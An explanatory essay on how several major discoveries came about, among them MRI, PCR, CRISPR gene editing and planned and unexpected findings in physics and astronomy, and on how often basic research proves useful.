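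### How a gradient turns frequency into position

MRI uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which Edward Purcell at Harvard and Felix Bloch at Stanford detected in ordinary matter in 1946. Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field they absorb and emit radio waves at a frequency proportional to the strength of the field:

frequency in megahertz = 42.57 × field in tesla

Purcell and Bloch were looking for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which Isidor Rabi had already measured in beams of molecules, so finding it was much less of a surprise than the discovery of X-rays. But they wanted to study atomic nuclei, and for the next two decades NMR was mainly a tool for physicists and chemists.

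In 1971 Raymond Damadian, a doctor in Brooklyn, reported that some tumours removed from rats had longer relaxation times than many normal tissues. Relaxation time is how long nuclei take to settle after radio waves disturb them. The finding gave doctors a reason to be interested in NMR, but no way to tell which part of a patient's body a signal came from.

The chemist Paul Lauterbur happened to be present that September when other researchers ran a similar experiment. Lauterbur (2003), in *All Science Is Interdisciplinary*, writes that he thought of a solution over dinner that evening. If the magnetic field were slightly stronger on one side of the body than the other, nuclei in different places would respond at different frequencies.

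Suppose the field is 1 tesla at the left edge of a sample and rises by 0.0001 tesla per centimetre to the right. Hydrogen at the left edge responds at 42.57 megahertz, and the frequency rises by about 4.3 kilohertz per centimetre. A signal 8.5 kilohertz above the lowest frequency must come from hydrogen 2 cm from the edge, and its strength shows how much hydrogen is there. All the hydrogen at the same distance from the edge responds at the same frequency, so the measurement gives a sum, just as an X-ray beam does. Turning the gradient to other directions gives more sums, and a computer can then work out the picture.

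Lauterbur tried the calculation on small grids with pencil and paper. Some mathematicians told him that it would obviously work and others that it would not. He then imaged two water-filled tubes, each 1 mm wide, by measuring them from four directions. He created the gradient by taking one of the coils meant to even out his NMR machine's magnetic field and turning it up "all the way" in the wrong direction, he told *Physics Today* (*Lauterbur and Mansfield Awarded Nobel Medicine Prize for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2003). *Nature* rejected his paper, then published it in 1973 after he added references to cancer. The organisation that handled his university's patents turned the invention down because it did not expect to recover the cost of applying for a patent.

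Peter Mansfield, a physicist in Nottingham, also began using gradients in 1973, before he knew of Lauterbur's paper. He wanted to see the structure of crystals. Resolving individual atoms would have taken impossibly steep gradients, so he tested the idea on thin sheets of camphor about 1 mm apart. By 1976 his group had imaged a student's finger. In 1977 he proposed a much faster method, echo-planar imaging. The signal from a radio pulse fades quickly, but rapidly reversing a gradient revives it as a series of echoes, so a scanner can collect the data for a whole slice after one pulse.

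Lauterbur and Mansfield shared a Nobel Prize in 2003, and Damadian's company took out newspaper advertisements protesting his exclusion. Damadian had foreseen using NMR to find cancer inside the body and received a patent in 1974 for a machine to do it. But according to Physics Today, his design lacked the gradients that all modern MRI machines depend on.

### The signal in the blood

MRI also led to a discovery that its inventors had not planned. Ogawa, Lee and colleagues (1990), in *Brain magnetic resonance imaging with contrast dependent on blood oxygenation*, showed that MRI can reveal how much oxygen the blood in the brain contains. According to Alzforum, Seiji Ogawa had seen that the contrast in images of rodents' brains weakened when the animals breathed pure oxygen. Blood that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic and disturbs the signal from the tissue around it, so it appears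 dark. Linus Pauling and Charles Coryell had discovered the magnetic difference between oxygenated and deoxygenated blood in 1936, so a physicist could in principle have predicted the effect on MRI.

The effect of brain activity is harder to guess. *Detection and Mitigation of Neurovascular Uncoupling in Brain Gliomas* explains that an active part of the brain gets brighter on the scan, because the extra blood flowing in brings more oxygen than the cells use. One would expect it to get darker, since active nerve cells use more oxygen. If the supply rose only in line with demand, the oxygen level in the blood would barely change and there would be little to see. In 1992 several groups used the signal to detect activity in people's brains, and functional MRI became one of the main tools of brain research. Mansfield's fast imaging suited it well, because researchers need to scan the brain repeatedly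 to follow the changes.

### What a planner could have known

Several people came up with CT independently, and both Lauterbur and Mansfield thought of using magnetic field gradients for MRI. This suggests that a capable researcher who knew about X-rays or NMR could work out how to make images with them. The experts who doubted these projects mostly underestimated how valuable the images would be.

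The underlying phenomena were much harder to plan for, including NMR, which did not surprise physicists as X-rays had. In a lecture reprinted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Magnetic resonance imaging*, Lauterbur said that medical needs had stimulated the development of MRI, but that it depended on the knowledge and instruments of physicists and chemists. A medical programme set up in 1940 to improve on X-rays would have had little reason to fund Purcell's experiment, which measured how hydrogen nuclei in a block of paraffin wax absorbed radio waves.

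## CRISPR and PCR: uses nobody had in view

Two of the most widely used tools in biology came from microbes that people were studying for other reasons. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes about a billion copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, enough to detect a trace of a virus in a swab. CRISPR lets researchers cut DNA at a chosen place to change a gene. The biologists who found the microbes did not have these uses in mind, but other scientists already wanted to detect mutations and edit genes.

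### From a hot spring to thirty doublings

In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied life in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. He and Hudson Freeze isolated the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in 1969, according to *The Thermococcales as a model system*. Life at such high temperatures was controversial then, according to *Complete Genome Sequence of Thermus aquaticus Y51MC23*. In 1976 Alice Chien and her colleagues described the bacterium's DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies its DNA, now called Taq. Chien did the work for a master's degree, and *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* notes that nobody foresaw how famous the enzyme would become.

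Kary Mullis made short pieces of DNA at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. One night in April 1983, as he drove to his cabin, he was thinking about how to read a single letter at a chosen place in human DNA, which would help detect mutations. He planned to use a primer, a short piece of DNA that sticks to a matching sequence and gives the polymerase a place to start copying. He added a second primer, on the opposite strand, as a check. Then he worried that stray DNA building blocks in the sample would spoil the result, and thought of using them up in a preliminary round of copying. He realised that the new copies would serve as templates too, so every round would double the amount of DNA between the primers. Starting with N₀ copies, *n* rounds give

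N = N₀ × 2ⁿ

Ten rounds of PCR multiply the target DNA by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about 1.07 billion. A target 110 letters long makes up about one part in 27 million of the human genome's 3 billion letters. After 30 perfect rounds, the copies made from one genome would contain nearly 40 times as many letters as the genome itself. Real reactions are less efficient. If each round copied only 80% of the targets, 30 rounds would give about 46 million copies.

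Two mistakes helped Mullis arrive at the idea of PCR. Mullis (1993) explains in *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* that he had not noticed his original experiment could never have worked on human DNA, because a single primer would have stuck to hundreds or thousands of places. He also rejected an enzyme that could have removed the stray building blocks, wrongly believing that heat would not permanently disable it. He wrote that he might have missed PCR had he known better. He was looking for a way to detect mutations and found one by a route he had not planned, so PCR fits Roberts's pseudoserendipity, although it turned out to do far more than he had wanted.

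Mullis searched the literature and found no sign that anyone had tried PCR. He thought there was "not a single unknown in the scheme", since others had already carried out every step. But in 1971 Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues, in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory, had already described copying DNA with two primers and suggested repeating the cycle. At that time primers were very slow to make, and biologists knew the sequences of hardly any genes, so they could not design primers to copy most of them. By 1983 biologists could sequence genes routinely, and a machine in Mullis's laboratory made primers faster than his colleagues could use them.

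### Why the first version was impractical

Mullis first tried the reaction in September 1983, in one tube and without repeated heating. In *The First Polymerase Chain Reaction*, he recalls that he had not ruled out that it would cycle by itself. The attempt failed, but by December he had faint evidence of a 25-letter copy. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) reports that colleagues largely ignored his poster on PCR the next summer, and that managers worried PCR would take resources from the company's main goals.

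Early PCR used a polymerase from *E. coli*. Each round began with heating the DNA to 94°C to separate its strands, which destroyed the enzyme, so somebody had to open every tube and add more. Thirty rounds on ten samples meant 300 additions. The enzyme also worked best at 37°C, at which primers stick to the wrong places as well as the right one. Henry Erlich, who led the team developing the method, told Spahich in *A Not-So-Simple Idea* that only about 1% of the DNA the team made was the target.

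Taq polymerase solved both problems, because it survives the heating and copies DNA at about 70°C, when primers bind much more selectively. Researchers could now close the tube and let a machine change the temperature. Once PCR existed, the value of a heat-stable enzyme was obvious. *Thermus aquaticus* was not the only possible source, since companies also sold a polymerase from its relative *Thermus thermophilus*. Without Brock's work, Cetus would have had to search for such a microbe itself, which would probably have delayed practical PCR but not prevented it.

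Cetus concentrated on medical diagnosis, and its scientists soon used PCR to measure HIV in patients' blood. PCR later became the basis of the standard test for Covid-19 (Kossakovski, 2021).

### Repeats that nobody could explain

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka were studying an enzyme gene in *E. coli* when they found five copies of a short sequence next to it, separated by regular gaps. Other researchers found similar repeats in the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. *The CRISPR conundrum* describes how these researchers began using the sequences in the gaps, now called spacers, to tell strains apart. CRISPR therefore had a practical use about a decade before anyone knew what it did for the bacteria.

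Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, came across repeats of this kind in 1992 while studying how a microbe from salt ponds copes with changes in salinity. He first suspected a sequencing error, then spent ten years on explanations that failed. One was that the repeats might help a dividing cell share out its DNA. When he put extra copies into a related microbe, fewer cells survived, which seemed to support this idea. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera now suggest in *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria* that the extra repeats may have led the cells to attack their own chromosomes.

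In 2003 Mojica found that one spacer in a strain of *E. coli* matched a virus that infects *E. coli*, but that this strain was known to resist. His group then compared about 4,500 spacers with public databases and found matches for 88, or about 2%. Of these, 47 matched viruses, 10 matched plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria), and 31 matched chromosomes. Mojica concluded that microbes store pieces of invaders' DNA and use them to recognise the same invaders later.

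Four journals rejected Francisco Mojica's paper proposing that CRISPR defends microbes against viruses before a fifth published it in 2005. The microbiologist John van der Oost says in Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins* that such a defence had seemed "way too sophisticated" for simple microbes. But two French groups, one of them a defence ministry laboratory studying plague bacteria, had independently found matches between CRISPR sequences and viral DNA. Carl Zimmer's *Breakthrough DNA Editor Borne of Bacteria* reports that the biologist Eugene Koonin recognised a defence against viruses as soon as he heard about the matches.

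The food company Danisco had a commercial reason to test the idea, because viruses kept infecting the bacteria it sold for making yoghurt and cheese. In experiments published in 2007, its scientists and the Canadian virus expert Sylvain Moineau exposed one of these bacteria to two viruses. The survivors had added pieces of virus DNA as new spacers, and those with more new spacers were more resistant. The few viruses that could still infect them had a single-letter change in the matching sequence. The bacteria also needed a protein now called Cas9 to resist infection.

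### A new route to an old aim

In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer in Chicago showed that CRISPR recognises DNA, not the RNA copies that cells make from it. They inserted an extra stretch into a target gene, one that cells cut out of the RNA but leave in the DNA. If CRISPR recognised RNA, this would have made no difference, but the bacteria lost their protection. Marraffini and Sontheimer predicted that CRISPR might be able to edit genes in other organisms and applied for a patent, but they had too little experimental evidence and eventually abandoned the application.

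In 2012 Virginijus Siksnys's group in Vilnius and a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna independently showed that Cas9 could cut DNA in a test tube at a place they chose by changing a guide RNA, which matches 20 letters of the target. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences. The human genome has about 6 billion places where one could start, counting both strands, so a random sequence has less than a 1% chance of appearing in it. Cas9 can still cut in the wrong place because it tolerates some mismatches. In January 2013 groups led by Feng Zhang and George Church reported using Cas9 to edit genes in human cells.

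For decades, biologists had wanted to change specific genes. Lander recounts in *The Heroes of CRISPR* that in the late 1980s they learned to replace a chosen gene in mouse cells, but the method worked in only about one cell in a million. In the mid-1990s they found that cutting both strands of the DNA at the right spot made the change far more likely, so they began looking for a way to cut wherever they wanted.

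Researchers had two working methods of gene editing before CRISPR. Zinc-finger nucleases join a cutting enzyme to protein segments that each recognise about three letters of DNA. In 2005 the company Sangamo used one to correct a mutation that causes severe immune deficiency in human cells. TALENs instead use segments that each recognise one letter. These are copied from the proteins of a plant-infecting bacterium, and biologists worked out how they recognise DNA in 2009. In 2014 doctors reported giving 12 people with HIV their own immune cells after editing them with zinc-finger nucleases, and in 2015 a London hospital gave TALEN-edited cells to a baby with leukaemia. But both methods require researchers to build a new protein for every target, whereas CRISPR requires only a new piece of RNA.

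People foresaw the aim of gene editing and many of its uses, but not CRISPR. Nobody planning a gene-editing programme in 1995 could have named it, because nobody yet knew that the CRISPR repeats were part of a bacterial defence against viruses. A broad survey of such defences would still have been a reasonable bet, because they had already supplied the restriction enzymes that made genetic engineering possible in the 1970s. Without CRISPR, researchers would have kept editing genes with TALENs, more slowly and at greater cost.

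### Could it have come sooner?

Twenty-five years passed between Ishino's report and the test-tube experiments of 2012. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has cited this gap to argue that such discoveries could come faster. Whether he is right depends on what each step required.

| Step | Year | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that many microbes have the repeats | 2000 | New data: 26 complete genomes were public by then |
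| Matching spacers to viruses | 2003 | New data: larger databases of DNA sequences |
| Proving immunity | 2007 | Mojica's idea and long-established methods |
| Showing that CRISPR targets DNA, and proposing gene editing | 2008 | An idea and standard genetics |
| Seeing where Cas9 cuts | 2010 | A lucky find: strains in which cutting was unusually slow |
| Finding the second RNA that Cas9 needs | 2011 | New data: fast sequencing of all the RNA in a cell |
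| Cutting at chosen places in a test tube | 2012 | Knowledge of all the parts, and standard biochemistry |
| Editing human cells | 2013 | More than a year of trial and error |

Before about 2000, the main obstacle was lack of data. Mojica had compared spacers with the databases before 2003 and found no matches. By 1989 biologists had found about 19 spacers in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At the 2003 match rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of the 19 would match is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%, assuming the spacers are independent, which is only roughly true. The chance in 1989 would have been lower, because the databases held far fewer virus sequences.

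More time could have been saved after 2003. Mojica's paper appeared more than a year after he first submitted it, largely because of a long review at the fifth journal, and only a handful of laboratories worked on CRISPR. In 2011, Siksnys's group published work showing that a whole CRISPR system from the yoghurt bacterium also worked in *E. coli*, a distant species. Others could have tried this soon after 2007. But an editing tool that researchers could easily redesign also required the second RNA, which Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found by sequencing a microbe's RNA without looking for CRISPR. Better luck and more interest might have saved perhaps two to four years of the 25.

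Lander argues that the repeats, their function and the second RNA all came from open-ended exploration of large datasets. He is right about the function and the second RNA, but Ishino and Mojica first saw the repeats in short stretches of DNA that they were sequencing for other reasons. Lander also had a stake in this history, because he ran the institute where Zhang worked, which was in a patent dispute with Doudna's university. Critics said he gave Doudna and Charpentier too little credit.

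### The first patients

British regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023 for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, beta thalassaemia. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use Cas9 to disable a genetic switch that turns off fetal haemoglobin, and return the cells. Researchers had good reason to expect this to work, because patients who naturally keep making fetal haemoglobin have milder disease. In the main trial, 29 of 31 sickle cell patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Sangamo had also begun patient trials of a zinc-finger nuclease aimed at the same switch.

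In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia properly because of a rare mutation. Their team designed a treatment for his mutation in about six months, using a modified form of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he went home in June. His doctors did not call it a cure, and without a liver sample they could not tell how many cells they had corrected. The team could plan every step only because the tool already existed.

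### The studies that led nowhere

Lander's first lesson from CRISPR is that medical breakthroughs often have "completely unpredictable origins", but his history starts from a success and works backwards. To judge how often curiosity-driven research produces something useful, we would also need to know how many comparable studies found no use, and nobody seems to have counted them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, for example, biologists described several other families of repeated sequences in bacteria, including REP, ERIC and BOX. Like CRISPR, these helped biologists tell strains apart, but none has led to a tool of similar value to CRISPR gene editing.

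Other evidence shows that important advances draw on basic research, but it also doesn't measure how much basic research goes unused. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites research that traced the cancer drug ipilimumab to 433 publications over 46 years and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor to 355 over 47 years. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* found that clinical articles had cited the original papers behind all but one of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018.

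A better test is to start with a group of papers and follow them forward. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 articles from leading basic science journals in 1979–83 that all clearly promised a major medical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Only five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use. A random sample of basic research might do worse, because these researchers already had a use in mind. But 20 years may be too short. The first CRISPR therapy came 36 years after Ishino's paper, so his work would have counted as a failure in a study like this.

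Links between papers and patents suggest that a much larger share of research proves useful. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed citations among 32 million research articles and 4.8 million American patents. They found that 80% of the articles with at least one citation connected to a later patent, usually through a chain of two to four citations. This is weak evidence of usefulness, because an inventor may not have needed a paper several citations back, many patents never lead to a product, and the 80% leaves out papers that nobody cited. The share of basic studies that prove useful could therefore be a few per cent or well over half, depending on what counts as a use and how long one waits.

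## Physics and astronomy: predicted and unpredicted discoveries

Physicists can sometimes calculate what they will find before anyone has seen it, which doctors and biologists can rarely do. Theorists predicted Neptune, the neutrino, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, and others then searched for them. But researchers found radioactivity, superconductivity and pulsars without looking for them. Astronomers have tried to count the surprises in their own field, and their figures range from about half to nine-tenths of major discoveries.

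### Discoveries that began as calculations

William Herschel found Uranus unexpectedly in 1781 while surveying stars, as *Accidental Astronomy* recounts, and its motion later led astronomers to Neptune. Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He used Newton's law of gravity to work out where that planet should be, and presented his final figures on 31 August 1846. On 23 September Johann Galle looked there from Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the predicted spot. Le Verrier had put the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun, but this error had little effect on its predicted direction in the sky that year.

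In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed slightly with Newton's law. He proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, and astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, his new theory of gravity.

Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 as an unseen particle that carried away the energy that seemed to vanish when a nucleus emitted an electron. Theorists soon calculated that neutrinos would pass through almost anything, and in 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. They had not foreseen nuclear reactors, which emit neutrinos in enormous numbers. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines knew from theory that a reactor neutrino hitting a proton should cause a flash of light in their detector, then another a few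 microseconds later. In 1956 they reported detecting about three such pairs of flashes an hour beside a reactor in South Carolina.

| Prediction | Predicted | Detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 1846 | 1846 | About three weeks |
| A radio signal from hydrogen at 21 cm | 1944 | 1951 | 7 years |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years |
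| Yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions | 1543 | 1838 | 295 years |

The gaps between prediction and discovery mostly reflect how hard it was to build a good enough instrument. Copernicus expected the stars to appear to shift as the Earth moved around the Sun, but the shift is tiny because even a nearby star is about 600,000 times as far away as the Sun, as Harwit notes in *Physicists and astronomy* (1981).

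Gravitational waves are even harder to measure. A wave changes a length L by a small amount ΔL, and its strength is

h = ΔL / L

The first gravitational wave that anyone detected changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. The American observatory LIGO has arms 4 km long, so their length changed by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Physicists had predicted such waves, but most expected LIGO's first signal to come from two colliding neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. Instead it came from two black holes of about 30 solar masses each, heavier than any black holes formed from stars that astronomers had found before.

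Ekers (2010) explains in *Big and Small* that physicists can plan a search when a theory has few adjustable quantities, because such a theory allows few outcomes and can be tested with a single well-chosen measurement. The theory behind the Higgs boson left one important number unknown, the particle's mass. For every possible mass, physicists could calculate how often a collider would make the particle and what it would decay into, so they knew how large a machine they needed and what result would count as failure.

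A complex phenomenon allows so many outcomes that theorists can predict almost anything, which makes each prediction less informative. *SNAD* (2026), a paper on a project that searches sky surveys for anomalies, lists wormholes and Dyson spheres (structures a civilisation might build around a star) among the things that theorists have predicted but nobody has confirmed.

### Radioactivity, superconductivity and pulsars

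Early in 1896, soon after the discovery of X-rays, the French physicist Henri Becquerel wondered whether substances that glow after exposure to light also emit such rays. He put uranium salts on wrapped photographic plates in sunlight, and the plates darkened as he expected. Then the weather turned cloudy, and he left some prepared plates in a drawer. When he developed them on 1 March, he expected faint images but found strong ones. Uranium gave off radiation without sunlight, and he soon found that uranium compounds that did not glow did the same. Silvanus Thompson in London made a similar observation at about the same time, so the cloudy weather probably made little difference to when physicists discovered radioactivity.

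Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in Leiden during planned experiments on the electrical resistance of cold metals. He had liquefied helium in 1908, which let him cool metals to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Some physicists expected the resistance to level off, others expected it to fall smoothly towards zero, and Lord Kelvin had suggested that it would rise again. In 1911 Onnes's team found that the resistance of mercury vanished suddenly at about 4.2 K. Theorists did not explain why until 1957.

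Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had planned to study metals at very low temperatures, but he did not foresee superconductivity. By 1913 he was already proposing powerful magnets made of superconducting wire. His own wires lost their superconductivity in quite weak magnetic fields, so such magnets were not practical until better materials became available in the 1960s. Most MRI scanners now use them.

The discovery of pulsars also came from a planned project. Kellermann and colleagues trace the project to Margaret Clark, a Cambridge student who noticed in the early 1960s that some radio sources flickered when they were close to the Sun in the sky. Antony Hewish, a colleague of her supervisor, designed a telescope with electronics fast enough to record this flickering. In 1967 another student, Jocelyn Bell, was checking miles of the telescope's paper charts by hand when she noticed a bit of "scruff"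 that returned every 23 hours and 56 minutes. The stars return to the same place in the sky at that interval, so the signal was unlikely to come from people on Earth. It turned out to pulse about once a second, and astronomers soon concluded that it came from a spinning neutron star.

Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had proposed neutron stars in the 1930s, but Bell and Hewish did not know of their paper. Kellermann and colleagues add that a US Air Force officer, Charles Schisler, independently found ten pulsars on a missile-warning radar in Alaska. He recognised the same interval from his training in navigating by the stars, but the military kept his work secret for decades.

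Pulsars then helped confirm the much older prediction of gravitational waves. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found a pulsar orbiting another dense star, and they later showed that the orbit was shrinking as expected if gravitational waves were carrying energy away.

### Ten of seventeen

The most quoted count for astronomy appears in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (Norris, 2016), which reports that Ekers examined 17 major discoveries from the previous 60 years and classed seven as planned tests and ten (59%) as unexpected. *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (Norris, Basu and colleagues, 2014) had reported the same analysis as covering 18 discoveries, seven planned and 11 unexpected.

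The 17 discoveries come from a 2004 paper led by Peter Wilkinson, in which Kellermann and colleagues listed major discoveries made with radio telescopes between 1933 and 1997. The count therefore covers only radio astronomy, which may well have produced a disproportionate number of surprises because it was new. Ekers found that unexpected discoveries were more common in the field's early years than later.

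The 2004 paper also gives another count, in which 11 of the 17 discoveries were not a direct result of theory. Theorists had predicted two of those 11, including the microwave background, but the predictions played no part in the discoveries. If a prediction counts whether or not the discoverers knew of it, nine of the 17 (53%) were unexpected. Also counting the prediction of neutron stars as a prediction of pulsars would reduce that to eight.

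A later list seems to show even more surprise, but it considers only whether the telescopes' designers foresaw each discovery. Wilkinson (2015), in *The SKA and the Unknown Unknowns*, adds ten radio discoveries and says that the designers fully foresaw none of them and partly foresaw only one. Designers of a general-purpose telescope cannot foresee everything that people will do with it, so this method counts some discoveries as surprises even though the observers knew what they were looking for. One of the ten is a slow wobble in a pulsar's spin, which general relativity predicts. Another is the measurement of winds on Saturn's moon Titan, which astronomers made on purpose by tracking a space probe as it fell.

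### Hubble's top ten

Norris also compares what the Hubble Space Telescope was meant to do with what it became known for. He takes its ten greatest discoveries from a *National Geographic* list that he admits is subjective.

| How the discovery was planned | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Key project in the funding proposal | The expansion rate of the universe |
| Planned by individual scientists | Galaxies that host quasars; masses of giant black holes; atmospheres of planets around other stars; planetary nebulae (shells of gas from dying stars) |
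| Unplanned | Dark energy; the crash of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 into Jupiter; the deep fields (long exposures of small patches of sky); discs of dust around young stars in Orion; galaxies where gamma-ray bursts occur |

Norris reports that 90% of the discoveries were unexpected if only key projects count as planned, and 50% if individual scientists' plans count too. Later in the paper, he writes of "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected" as if that were the general rule.

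Even the 50% figure is debatable. Within about two months of discovering Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in March 1993, astronomers knew it would probably hit Jupiter in July 1994, which gave them more than a year to prepare. For the first deep field, in 1995, the telescope's director set aside about ten days to photograph an apparently empty patch of sky. Nobody could have included the comet in a funding proposal in the 1970s, but astronomers planned both observations. The table also lists the atmospheres of distant planets as planned, although nobody had found a planet around another Sun-like star when Hubble was launched in 1990.

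Hubble also did what its planners had promised. *From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* (2015) says that Hubble's early key projects met their goals, including measuring the universe's expansion rate. The magazine's list omits two of the three key projects, which shows only that its editors found other results more exciting.

### A slowing that turned out to be a speeding up

Dark energy is the only discovery on Hubble's list to have won a Nobel Prize, though much of the evidence came from telescopes on the ground. In the 1990s two teams set out to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. They used a type of exploding star that always reaches nearly the same true brightness, so that its apparent brightness shows how far away it is. The quantity they wanted is called the deceleration parameter, and it is

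q = Ωₘ/2 − Ω_Λ

Here Ωₘ is the density of matter and Ω_Λ the density of dark energy, a form of energy that pushes space apart. Both are fractions of the density that would make space flat. Without dark energy, q cannot be negative, and only its size is left to measure.

In 1998 both teams reported that the distant supernovae were fainter than expected. One team found them 10–15% farther away than they would be in a universe with little matter and no dark energy, which makes them about a fifth fainter. Current estimates put the density parameters near 0.3 for matter (Ωₘ) and 0.7 for dark energy (Ω_Λ). These values give a deceleration parameter (q) of about −0.55, and a negative q means the expansion is speeding up.

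The teams knew what they wanted to measure and how, but they expected the opposite result. Existing theory did allow for what they found. Harwit (2003), in *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding*, recalls that Einstein had put a term like Ω_Λ into his equations to keep the universe from expanding or contracting. He wanted to remove it once astronomers found that the universe was expanding, but nobody found a proper theoretical reason to. Norris lists dark energy as unplanned, which is true of the result, although the teams had planned the measurement.

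### Why new instruments bring surprises

Norris argues that most unexpected discoveries come from observing in a way that nobody could before. A new telescope might detect fainter objects, finer detail, faster changes or a different wavelength. Bell's telescope was unusual because it could track rapid changes over a large part of the sky. In the late 1960s, American satellites designed to detect gamma rays from secret nuclear tests detected gamma-ray bursts, which are among the most powerful explosions known.

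Harwit found the same pattern in a list of 43 kinds of cosmic objects and events. Most of those discovered between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the technique that made them visible, and none came from an instrument more than 25 years old.

Discovery also depends on choosing a new range in which the signal can be detected. Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories discovered radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s while tracing interference on transatlantic telephone calls. Kellermann (2025), in *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture*, explains that at longer wavelengths the upper atmosphere would have blocked the signal, and at shorter ones it would have been too weak for Jansky's equipment. Grote Reber, a radio engineer who built a dish in his backyard in 1937, tried 3,300 MHz and then 910 MHz because the theory of the time implied that the signal would be strongest at high frequencies.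 He heard nothing at either frequency, and finally detected the signal at 160 MHz. Reber's work, like the discovery of dark energy, can be divided into a planned part and an unexpected one. Ekers, in *Golden Age of Radio Astronomy*, notes that Reber had planned to map the sky but that the kind of radiation he found was unexpected.

Theory also delayed some discoveries. In 1968 an American observatory rejected a proposal to look for radio signals from water in space, because calculations suggested the signals would be too weak to detect. According to Kellermann and colleagues, another group then found remarkably strong signals with a much smaller antenna. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often theorists are wrong, because the proposals that committees were right to reject are mostly forgotten.

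Norris suggests that unexplored ranges presumably hold as many discoveries as explored ranges of the same size. His examples cannot establish this because they are all successes. A fairer test is to predict that a new instrument will find something unexpected and then see whether it does.

### Odd radio circles

Norris made such a prediction about his own project, the Evolutionary Map of the Universe (EMU), a survey of the southern sky with an Australian radio telescope. *The Evolutionary Map of the Universe Pilot Survey* (2021) reports that the team was still surprised when the survey found faint rings of radio emission that only radio telescopes could detect. *Unexpected Circular Radio Objects at High Galactic Latitude* (2020) named them odd radio circles. Norris had expected to need machine learning because there would be too much data for people to look through, but people found the first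 three by eye in the pilot images, which covered 270 square degrees of sky.

Software has since found more odd radio circles. Gupta, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Odd Radio Circles and Other Peculiars in the First Year*, ran a program on about 3 million radio sources from 4,500 square degrees. It flagged 1,794 as peculiar, and the team checked these by eye and found five new circles and two possible ones. The program was trained on examples that included odd radio circles, so it was better suited to finding more of them than to finding something entirely new. The search found only about one circle per 900 square degrees, compared with one per 90 in the pilot survey. The pilot area may have contained unusually many circles, or the program may be missing some.

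The four new circles with known distances are roughly 500,000 to 1.4 million light-years across, several times the width of the Milky Way. They may be shock waves spreading from a central galaxy, or jets of gas seen end-on. *ASKAP EMU detection of an Odd Radio Circle (ORC) candidate* (2026) reports that their origin is still under investigation. It leaves open whether the object it describes is an odd radio circle, the remains of an exploded star, or gas thrown off by a nearby star. The survey found a surprise, as Norris predicted, but it is too early to say whether odd radio circles matter as much as pulsars.

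### What Webb found

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, detects much fainter infrared light than earlier telescopes could. Astronomers wanted this sensitivity mainly to see the first galaxies, whose light has been stretched to longer wavelengths by the expansion of space. Webb found those galaxies, but many more of them were bright than most models had predicted. One of the bright galaxies, announced in 2025, dates from about 280 million years after the Big Bang.

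In 2023 astronomers also reported early galaxies that seemed too massive to have formed in the time available. Some of these galaxies turned out to get part of their brightness from growing black holes, so they contain fewer stars than first estimated and conflict less with theory.

Hardly anyone had foreseen the "little red dots", small red objects that Webb has found in large numbers, mostly from the universe's first 1.5 billion years. Astronomers first took many of them for compact galaxies full of stars. In January 2026 researchers in Copenhagen argued that they are young black holes wrapped in dense gas, with about a hundredth of the mass estimated earlier. Webb's planners had chosen the right instrument for observing the first galaxies, and it also revealed the red dots because they shine at the same wavelengths.

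### Why particle physics has fewer surprises

The Standard Model of particle physics describes 17 kinds of particle. Physicists had clearly predicted at least ten of these before anyone detected them: three of the six quarks, all three neutrinos, the gluon, the W and Z particles and the Higgs boson. The ten include every one of the 17 first detected after 1975. By contrast, ten of the 17 discoveries in Ekers's list were unexpected.

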